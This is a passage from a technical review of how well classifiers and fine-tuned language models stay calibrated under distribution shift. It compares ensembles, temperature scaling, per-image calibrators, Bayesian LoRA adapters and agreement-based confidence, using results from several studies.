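The classifier is now underconfident by four points on familiar images. But if its accuracy falls to 85% at a new hospital while its confidence stays the same, it will be overconfident there by six points instead of ten.

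On all eight tasks, calibrators that used textures gave single networks trained from scratch the best ECE and Brier scores under shift, but often a worse ECE on familiar images. The textures helped whether or not they resembled the images in the task, which suggests that they mostly made the calibrated predictions less confident rather than providing information about the coming shift.

### Ensembles of three

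Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three networks drawn at random from those they had already trained for a task. Members could therefore differ in architecture or pretraining, unlike those of a standard deep ensemble. This avoids the problem of members all starting from one pretrained network, but the results may not hold for ensembles whose members do.

Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members were on average, with every calibration method tested. The improvement was larger in the Brier score than in ECE. When calibration comes before averaging, Jensen's inequality guarantees a better Brier score than the average member's, so the lower ECE is more informative. The paper also states in its practical guidelines that ensembling improves in-distribution calibration regardless of the method. This can't be true in general, because averaging perfectly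 calibrated networks that disagree makes the ensemble underconfident.

Temperature scaling each member before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted images than scaling the finished ensemble. On in-distribution images, scaling the finished ensemble gave the lower ECE for five of the eight tasks. Rahaman and Thiery had recommended scaling after averaging, mainly based on in-distribution results, so the two studies largely agree. Averaging makes predictions underconfident, which worsens calibration on in-distribution images but helps when accuracy falls under shift.

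Scaling first may have a second advantage when the members have different architectures, because an overconfident member has too much influence on the average. Suppose there are two categories, and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.05. The average is 0.48, so the ensemble is wrong. If the third member is overconfident and its own temperature is 2, scaling raises its probability to 0.19 and the average to 0.53, so the ensemble is right.

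Textures had helped single networks but often made ensembles worse. ECE rose on shifted retinal photographs, mammograms and tumour slides, and rose even more on unshifted images. This is probably because averaging had already lowered confidence, and the textures lowered it too far. The study's best results came from fine-tuning pretrained networks, scaling each one on ordinary calibration images and then averaging them. When no shift is expected, scaling after averaging works better.

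### Calibrating for a shift in advance

Other researchers have designed post-hoc methods specifically for shift. Because the shift cannot be known in advance, each method depends on an assumption about it.

Salvador and colleagues assume that a familiar corruption can stand in for an unfamiliar shift. They make five pixelated copies of the calibration images, each coarser than the last, and fit a temperature to each copy and to the originals. For a new batch of images, they calculate the network's average confidence and use the temperature from the copy with the closest average. This needs no labels for the new images, and 100 of them were enough. A simpler version fits one temperature to all six sets together and needs no new images.

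The table gives ECE for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNetV2 and on black-and-white sketches of ImageNet categories. The last column is an average over 12 shifts between artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, for networks that were also trained on unlabelled images of the new kind. CPCS and TransCal are earlier methods that reweight the old images to resemble the new ones.

| | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Average of 12 shifts |
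|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| CPCS | 0.053 | 0.388 | 0.139 |
| TransCal | 0.123 | 0.522 | 0.113 |
| All copies together | 0.047 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| Best-matching copy | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.143 |

Choosing the best-matching copy helped a lot on sketches and very little on ImageNetV2, and it did slightly worse than no calibration in the last column. The reweighting methods failed badly on sketches. They had also calibrated poorly on corrupted photographs, which Salvador and colleagues attribute to weights that were badly estimated because clean and corrupted images differ so much. The same problem may explain the result on sketches. These comparisons included no ensembles.

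Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, use the original calibration images but change the proportion of mistakes among them. Their ensemble consists of two calibrators for one network. They fit the first on the ordinary calibration set. For the second, they discard most of the correctly classified images until there are ten errors for every correct answer, an accuracy of about 9%. For new images, they blend the logits from the two calibrators:

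$$z = \alpha z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha) z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration images}}$$

If average confidence drops from 80% to 60%, *α* is 0.75 and the hard calibrator has a quarter of the weight. The method assumes that the new images are no easier than the first set and no harder than the second, and that the drop in confidence shows where they lie. For a 152-layer ResNet on sketches, the method lowered the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.158 to 0.104. On ImageNet-A, which is especially hard for ResNets, ECE fell only from 0.426 to 0.381.

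Zou and colleagues compared their method with a deep ensemble on the most severe corruptions. The ensemble's mean ECE was 0.161 on CIFAR-10 and 0.088 on ImageNet. Their method, combined with a calibrator that fits a smooth curve, reached 0.127 and 0.048 with a single network. But it had an advantage because it used the unlabelled test images to choose *α*, while the ensemble had no information about the shift. Applying the same blending to an ensemble would make a fairer comparison.

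### A separate correction for each image

The methods so far apply one correction to a whole batch, which is awkward if the batch mixes hospital scans from an old and a new machine. Density-aware calibration, from Tomani and colleagues in 2023, gives each image its own temperature. It measures how far the image's features at several layers of the network are from those of its nearest neighbours among known images, and lowers the prediction's confidence as the distance grows. It assumes that images the network is likely to get wrong have unusual features.

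Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon introduced in 2024, uses the size of the logits instead. The energy of an image with logits *z<sub>k</sub>* is

$$F(z) = -\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

which is very low when at least one logit is large. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve, *P*₁, to the energies of correctly classified images, and another, *P*₂, to those of misclassified images and textures. The temperature for an image is then

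$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

where *T*₀ is the ordinary temperature and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are fitted numbers. An image whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher temperature. The assumption is that mistakes on shifted images will have energies like those of familiar mistakes or textures.

Energy-based calibration had the best results on the standard corruption benchmarks, especially together with the density-aware method. On natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found it no better than temperature scaling with the same texture images, so those images probably explain most of its success. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on mammograms, worsened some results on tumour slides and made little difference on several other tasks. When they used energy-based calibration with ensembles, applying it before averaging was better for shifted images and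 afterwards was better for familiar ones, as with temperature scaling.

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, add an explicit answer to what a network should predict when nobody can trust it. Their method mixes the network's prediction *p<sub>f</sub>* with a fallback *p*₀:

$$p(y \mid x) = t(x)\,p_f(y \mid x) + \bigl(1-t(x)\bigr)\,p_0(y \mid x)$$

The weight *t*(*x*) shrinks towards zero as the image's features Φ(*x*) move away from the training data. The measure of distance is

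$$D(x) = (\Phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\Phi(x)-\mu)$$

where *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the training features. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where training images hardly vary. For regression, the default fallback is a bell curve with the mean and variance of the network's predictions on its training data. For classification, Ziomek and colleagues do the mixing on the logits.

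A small network learns how quickly *t*(*x*) should fall, using only held-out in-distribution data. This can work because some familiar images are more unusual than others, and predictions tend to be worse on those. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual images from the held-out set, results under shift usually worsened much more than when they removed the same number at random. The method therefore assumes that the link between distance and error among familiar images also holds for more distant ones, and that the fallback is sensible for them.

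The table gives ECE for two image classifiers on clean images and on images at the highest level of corruption. Ziomek and colleagues call the corrupted images out-of-distribution, although each has a known label.

| | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
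| Density-aware calibration | 0.039 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The ImageNet network, a vision transformer, had a lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones before any calibration. It was probably underconfident on clean images, so temperature scaling made it more confident and worsened its calibration under shift. TrustMix improved the network's calibration on clean images without this side effect. On corrupted images, TrustMix's advantage over no calibration was within the margin of error, and its NLL was slightly worse (3.28 against 3.25). On CIFAR-100, its lead over temperature scaling was also within the margin of error over three runs.

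These classification tests used only artificial corruptions. For regression, Ziomek and colleagues also used the weather data from *Shifts*. On new stations and periods, TrustMix had a median NLL of 0.24, compared with 1.64 for the original network and 0.26 for Monte Carlo dropout with rescaled variance. Dropout was the baseline most like an ensemble. They did not test deep ensembles, so it is unclear from these results whether TrustMix would replace one or only improve it.

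### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy*, from August 2026, tests pretrained networks without fine-tuning them. It covers 16 encoders, networks that turn a satellite image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final linear layer for each of four classification datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, modelled on real conditions, at five levels of severity.

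On clean images, the satellite encoders had a mean accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, nearly the same as those of the encoders trained on ordinary photographs. Mean accuracy across all the encoders fell from 84% to 34% at the third level of cloud, and to 15% at the fifth. The satellite encoders were more overconfident than the others at every level of every corruption.

| ECE at the third level of cloud | No calibration | Temperature scaling |
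|---|---|---|
| Encoders from satellite images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Encoders from ordinary photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, made almost no difference under cloud.

Ensembles helped only partly. For one satellite encoder, Prithvi, averaging lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. These ensembles were much weaker than ordinary deep ensembles, because each consisted of five linear layers on top of the same encoder. Training a linear layer on fixed features is a convex problem, with no separate local minima, so the five members tend towards the same solution wherever they start. If cloud makes the encoder produce misleading features, all five are affected. The result agrees with the poor performance of last-layer methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in 2019. It is weak evidence about ensembles of different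 encoders, which would be closer to the ones that worked for Roschewitz and colleagues.

Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process helped more, roughly halving ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, it tripled ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108, and the researchers had to change its settings before it trained reliably. The Gaussian process would suit a system that often processes cloudy images better than one that mostly processes clear ones.

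The researchers also tested whether discarding the least confident predictions would improve accuracy on the rest. Discarding 10% helped on clean images, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe, because many wrong predictions had high confidence. Methods that estimate a shift from the drop in average confidence, such as those of Salvador et al. and Zou et al., could easily underestimate it here.

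*Beyond Accuracy* recommends exploring the use of features instead of confidence, which might work better. But corruption changed the features of the satellite encoders less than those of the others. On a scale where 1 means that the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61. Encoders whose features changed least also tended to make more confident mistakes, although one of them, Panopticon, made the fewest of all. If distances follow the same pattern, methods such as TrustMix would get the weakest signal of corruption from some of the encoders that most need correction.

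## From 2022: language models under shift

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The text classifier in the 2019 comparison was tiny and trained only on newsgroup messages, whereas current language models have billions of parameters and are first trained on such a broad collection of text that few questions clearly fall outside it. Researchers therefore usually define shift relative to the much smaller dataset they used to fine-tune the model or calibrate its confidence.

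### Three ways to read confidence

A language model's confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. Evaluators take the probabilities of the tokens for the permitted answers and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.45 and the other three options 0.25 in total, the remaining 0.30 is on other tokens, and the confidence in "a" is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. NLL, the Brier score and ECE can then be computed as they are for image classifiers.

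Free-form answers have no fixed list of options, so researchers estimate a model's confidence in one of three ways. They can average the token probabilities over the whole response, usually with a geometric mean. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Or they can sample several answers to the same question and count how often they match.

These measures can differ widely when a model reasons at length before answering. If *r* is the reasoning and *a* the final answer to question *x*, then

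$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 12 half the time and to 15 the other half, and each chain of reasoning makes its answer almost certain. The tokens of the final answer then have a probability near 1 whichever chain the model produces, but two sampled answers match only half the time.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared the measures on nine open reasoning models and five question sets. The average ECE was 0.296 when confidence came from the answer's tokens, 0.268 from stated percentages, 0.197 from the whole response's tokens and 0.090 from agreement among 100 samples.

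### Ensembles of adapters

Fine-tuning often makes a language model overconfident. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on maths problems with diagrams only from 50.2% to 51.3%, but raised NLL from 1.75 to 4.76.

An ensemble might help, but storing several language models takes a lot of memory. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, note that two attempts in 2022 stopped at models with 1.5 billion parameters for this reason. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves the pretrained weights *W*\* alone and trains only a small added matrix, the adapter:

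$$W = W^* + \alpha BA$$

Here *α* is a fixed number, *B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W*\* has 16.8 million entries. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many. The 13-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used takes up 25 GB, and each adapter takes up 30 MB. Five adapters and one copy of the model take up about 25 GB, compared with 125 GB for five full models. Each member still requires its own pass through the whole model, so an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation per answer as a single model.

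The saving comes at the expense of diversity. Training starts with *B* at zero, so every member begins as exactly the same pretrained model, and only the random values in *A* differ. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *W*, and *α* is 1 for simplicity, one step of plain gradient descent with step size *η* gives

$$BA = -\eta\, G A^{\top} A$$

If all the members see the same examples, they start with the same *G*, and *AᵀA* only restricts each one to a different random set of eight directions. The members can become more different later, but they have much less freedom than networks that start from unrelated weights. Seligmann and colleagues' ensembles of fine-tuned language networks probably had the same problem.

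Fort and colleagues had found that random initialization contributed more to diversity in image networks than the order of the training data did. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for adapters. They also found that averaging could bring no benefit if they stopped training early or strongly penalized departures from the pretrained model's predictions.

### Tuned on one set of questions, tested on another

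Wang and colleagues' ensembles of five adapters usually had better accuracy and ECE than a single adapter, while Monte Carlo dropout barely helped. But an ensemble trained on 411 science and maths questions had an accuracy of 41%, an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04 on new questions of the same kind. Giving each of the four options a probability of 25% would result in an NLL of 1.39. A very strong penalty on large values in *B* prevented the worst rises in NLL. Ensembles also improved NLL and ECE on questions from other subjects.

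In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) set up the test that most later studies copied. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They then tested it on ARC, which also contains school science questions, and on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. One of the options is always correct, so all of these are shifted inputs.

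Their method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation, a bell curve around the trained weights, to the adapter alone. Under a linear approximation of the network, this gives each question's logits a bell curve of their own. With two options, if the difference between the logits has mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, the averaged probability is roughly

$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

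where the sigmoid is the two-option softmax. The square root acts as a temperature that varies from question to question. If *μ* is 4, the model would ordinarily have a confidence of 0.98. The confidence becomes 0.97 when *s* is 1 and 0.81 when *s* is 4.

| Tuned on OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | NLL | ECE | Health: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 67.9% | 1.30 | 0.222 | 48.3% | 2.09 | 0.342 |
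| Monte Carlo dropout | 67.7% | 1.24 | 0.214 | 48.2% | 2.05 | 0.335 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 69.0% | 1.15 | 0.185 | 48.4% | 1.95 | 0.310 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.2% | 0.90 | 0.088 | 49.1% | 1.50 | 0.179 |

The ensemble helped a little and Laplace-LoRA helped a lot, although on the health questions even Laplace-LoRA had a worse NLL than a uniform guess. Ashukha and colleagues found the opposite order for image classifiers, where the Laplace approximation performed worse than an ensemble of two independent networks. But they gave every method its best temperature before comparing them. Much of Laplace-LoRA's lead may come from lower confidence overall, which temperature scaling could also provide. When Yang and colleagues set aside labelled data and fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.261 to 0.046, compared with 0.075 for Laplace-LoRA, though Laplace-LoRA had a slightly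 better NLL (0.86 against 0.90).

They also averaged the last three checkpoints of a single training run, which gave a better NLL than three separately trained adapters on all six shifted sets. Earlier checkpoints are often less overconfident, which may have mattered more here than training the adapters independently.

*BLoB* (2024) applies the variational method of Blundell and colleagues to the matrix *A* of each adapter and averages ten random draws. It uses the same base model and tuning set, but takes its harder questions from college chemistry and physics.

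| Tuned on OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | NLL | ECE | Physics: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 66.2% | 1.16 | 0.222 | 28.8% | 1.66 | 0.296 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.0% | 1.08 | 0.195 | 29.2% | 1.67 | 0.295 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 67.3% | 0.86 | 0.076 | 30.6% | 1.39 | 0.175 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.1% | 0.81 | 0.058 | 31.6% | 1.36 | 0.139 |
| BLoB | 67.7% | 0.83 | 0.096 | 31.6% | 1.46 | 0.183 |

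In *BLoB*, the ensemble reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge by 66%, compared with 17% in the earlier study, although both used three adapters. *BLoB* averages the members' logits instead of their probabilities, but that tends to make an ensemble more confident, so it is unlikely to explain the larger improvement. How much the ensemble helps on this test is therefore quite uncertain. The physics results add little, because accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

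### Newer models and harder tests

Bayesian adapters have continued to do well on this test. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that Laplace-LoRA had the best ECE on OpenBookQA and ARC, but that its own method, which learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning, did better on three of the four exam subjects, with an ECE of 0.111 for computer science, 0.129 for health and 0.165 for law.

Calibration still worsens under shift with a newer base model, Llama 3.1. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results on this model for C-LoRA, an existing Bayesian method. Its expected calibration error was 0.065 on OpenBookQA and 0.071 on ARC-Challenge, but 0.265 on chemistry and 0.303 on physics.

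Samplawski and colleagues doubt that the test measures much about shift, because the scores depend heavily on what the base model had already learned. With Qwen3, a recent model family, fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling performed about as well as BLoB at every model size.

Samplawski and his co-authors added tests that depend less on prior knowledge. In one, they fine-tuned a model to answer questions about medical scans and then added random noise to the scans. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong. Bayesian adapters were much less certain, but so was an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling. Across all experiments, BLoB and two methods from 2025, TFB and ScalaBL, often did better than ensembles of ten adapters and took less time to train. Samplawski and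 three of his co-authors also developed ScalaBL, so an independent comparison would be useful. The advantage of Bayesian methods over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew.

Ensembles of adapters can also fail under a natural shift. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested five adapters, differing only in their random seeds, on questions about chest X-rays. On scans from the familiar hospital, the ensemble beat the other methods on every measure. On scans from another hospital, its accuracy was 72.6%, while a single adapter of the same type reached 91.4%. Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE there. Some of the five adapters were probably much worse than others at the new hospital, and an equal average gives them as much weight as the better ones.

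### Keeping the uncertainty of an early checkpoint

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues tried to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning. They noticed that ECE reached its minimum early in training, then rose while accuracy hardly improved. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the model at that point and starts training again with a penalty for moving away from the saved model's predictions. A second penalty uses the saved model's features similarly.

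The effect of the first penalty follows from a short calculation. Let *y* be the correct label, *p*ᵉ the early model's prediction and *β* the strength of the penalty. Without the second penalty, the training loss for one example is lowest at

$$p_k = \frac{y_k + \beta p^{e}_k}{1+\beta}$$

If the early model gave the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.7, the target with *β* = 0.2 is 0.95. Ordinary training would keep pushing the correct answer's probability towards 1.

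Researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Easy and tested it on three other datasets, including SciQ (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions).

| ECE after tuning on ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.065 | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.254 |
| Distillation | 0.038 | 0.166 | 0.052 | 0.218 |
| IB-EDL | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.161 |
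| EUA-Cal | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

SciQ was hardly a shift for the ordinary model, which had an accuracy of 92.4% there and 92.8% on ARC-Easy, with almost the same ECE on both. On CommonsenseQA its accuracy fell to 72.1%. EUA-Cal halved the ECE there, but some miscalibration remained. On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal was about two points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

Xie and colleagues did not include an ensemble of adapters in this comparison or report NLL. The closest method they tested was distillation from a calibrated ensemble, which improved on ordinary fine-tuning but was clearly worse than EUA-Cal. IB-EDL, another method from 2025, limits how much evidence the model can assign to an answer.

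### Agreement across languages and subjects

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes too much computation for most uses. Zollo and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor of how often a model's answers to the same question agree. They sampled two answers to each of many unlabelled questions and recorded 1 if the answers matched and 0 if they didn't. Each result is very noisy, but its expected value is the true agreement rate, so a predictor fitted to many questions can learn that rate. They then recalibrated the predictor on further pairs of answers. For a new question, the model gives one answer and the predictor estimates how often other answers would match it.

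To test the predictor under shift, they trained it on maths problems in some languages and tested it on others, for example training on Romance languages and testing on the rest. They also tested how well it transferred between two sets of maths problems and among three sets of factual questions.

| ECE | New languages | New maths set | New factual set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
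| Stated percentage | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Predictor trained on agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Only the predictor uses calibration data, so only it faces a shift here, and the other three measures would score about the same without one. The predictor's ECE on maths was 0.046 when the calibration and test questions came from the same set, and roughly doubled when the test questions came from the other set. Recalibrating token probabilities with agreement also transferred badly between the maths sets, with an ECE of 0.140, worse than without recalibration.

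Direct agreement avoids this problem because it is measured on answers to the new question itself. It can still be a poor guide to correctness, since a model that gives the same false answer every time has perfect agreement.

Sampling one model repeatedly measures only that model's own uncertainty, while an ensemble's uncertainty also includes the differences between its members. Suppose one trained model always answers 12 and another always answers 15. Repeated sampling of either model would show no uncertainty, but averaging the two gives each answer a probability of 50%. Samplawski and colleagues likewise say that repeated answers cannot reveal uncertainty about the model's parameters. Zollo and colleagues did not test ensembles, so their results don't show whether agreement among one model's answers or agreement among an ensemble's members is more reliable under shift.

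Training may improve the calibration of the confidence percentages that language models state. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. After training on maths, the models were better calibrated on difficult science questions and trivia, but still visibly miscalibrated.

None of these studies reports calibration under shift for the leading commercial models of 2026, and Zollo and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't train adapters in the standard way on models with private weights, but they can sample answers. A version of the agreement predictor that uses only the question and answer text had an average ECE of 0.083 on the open models, almost the same as the version that uses the models' internal values.
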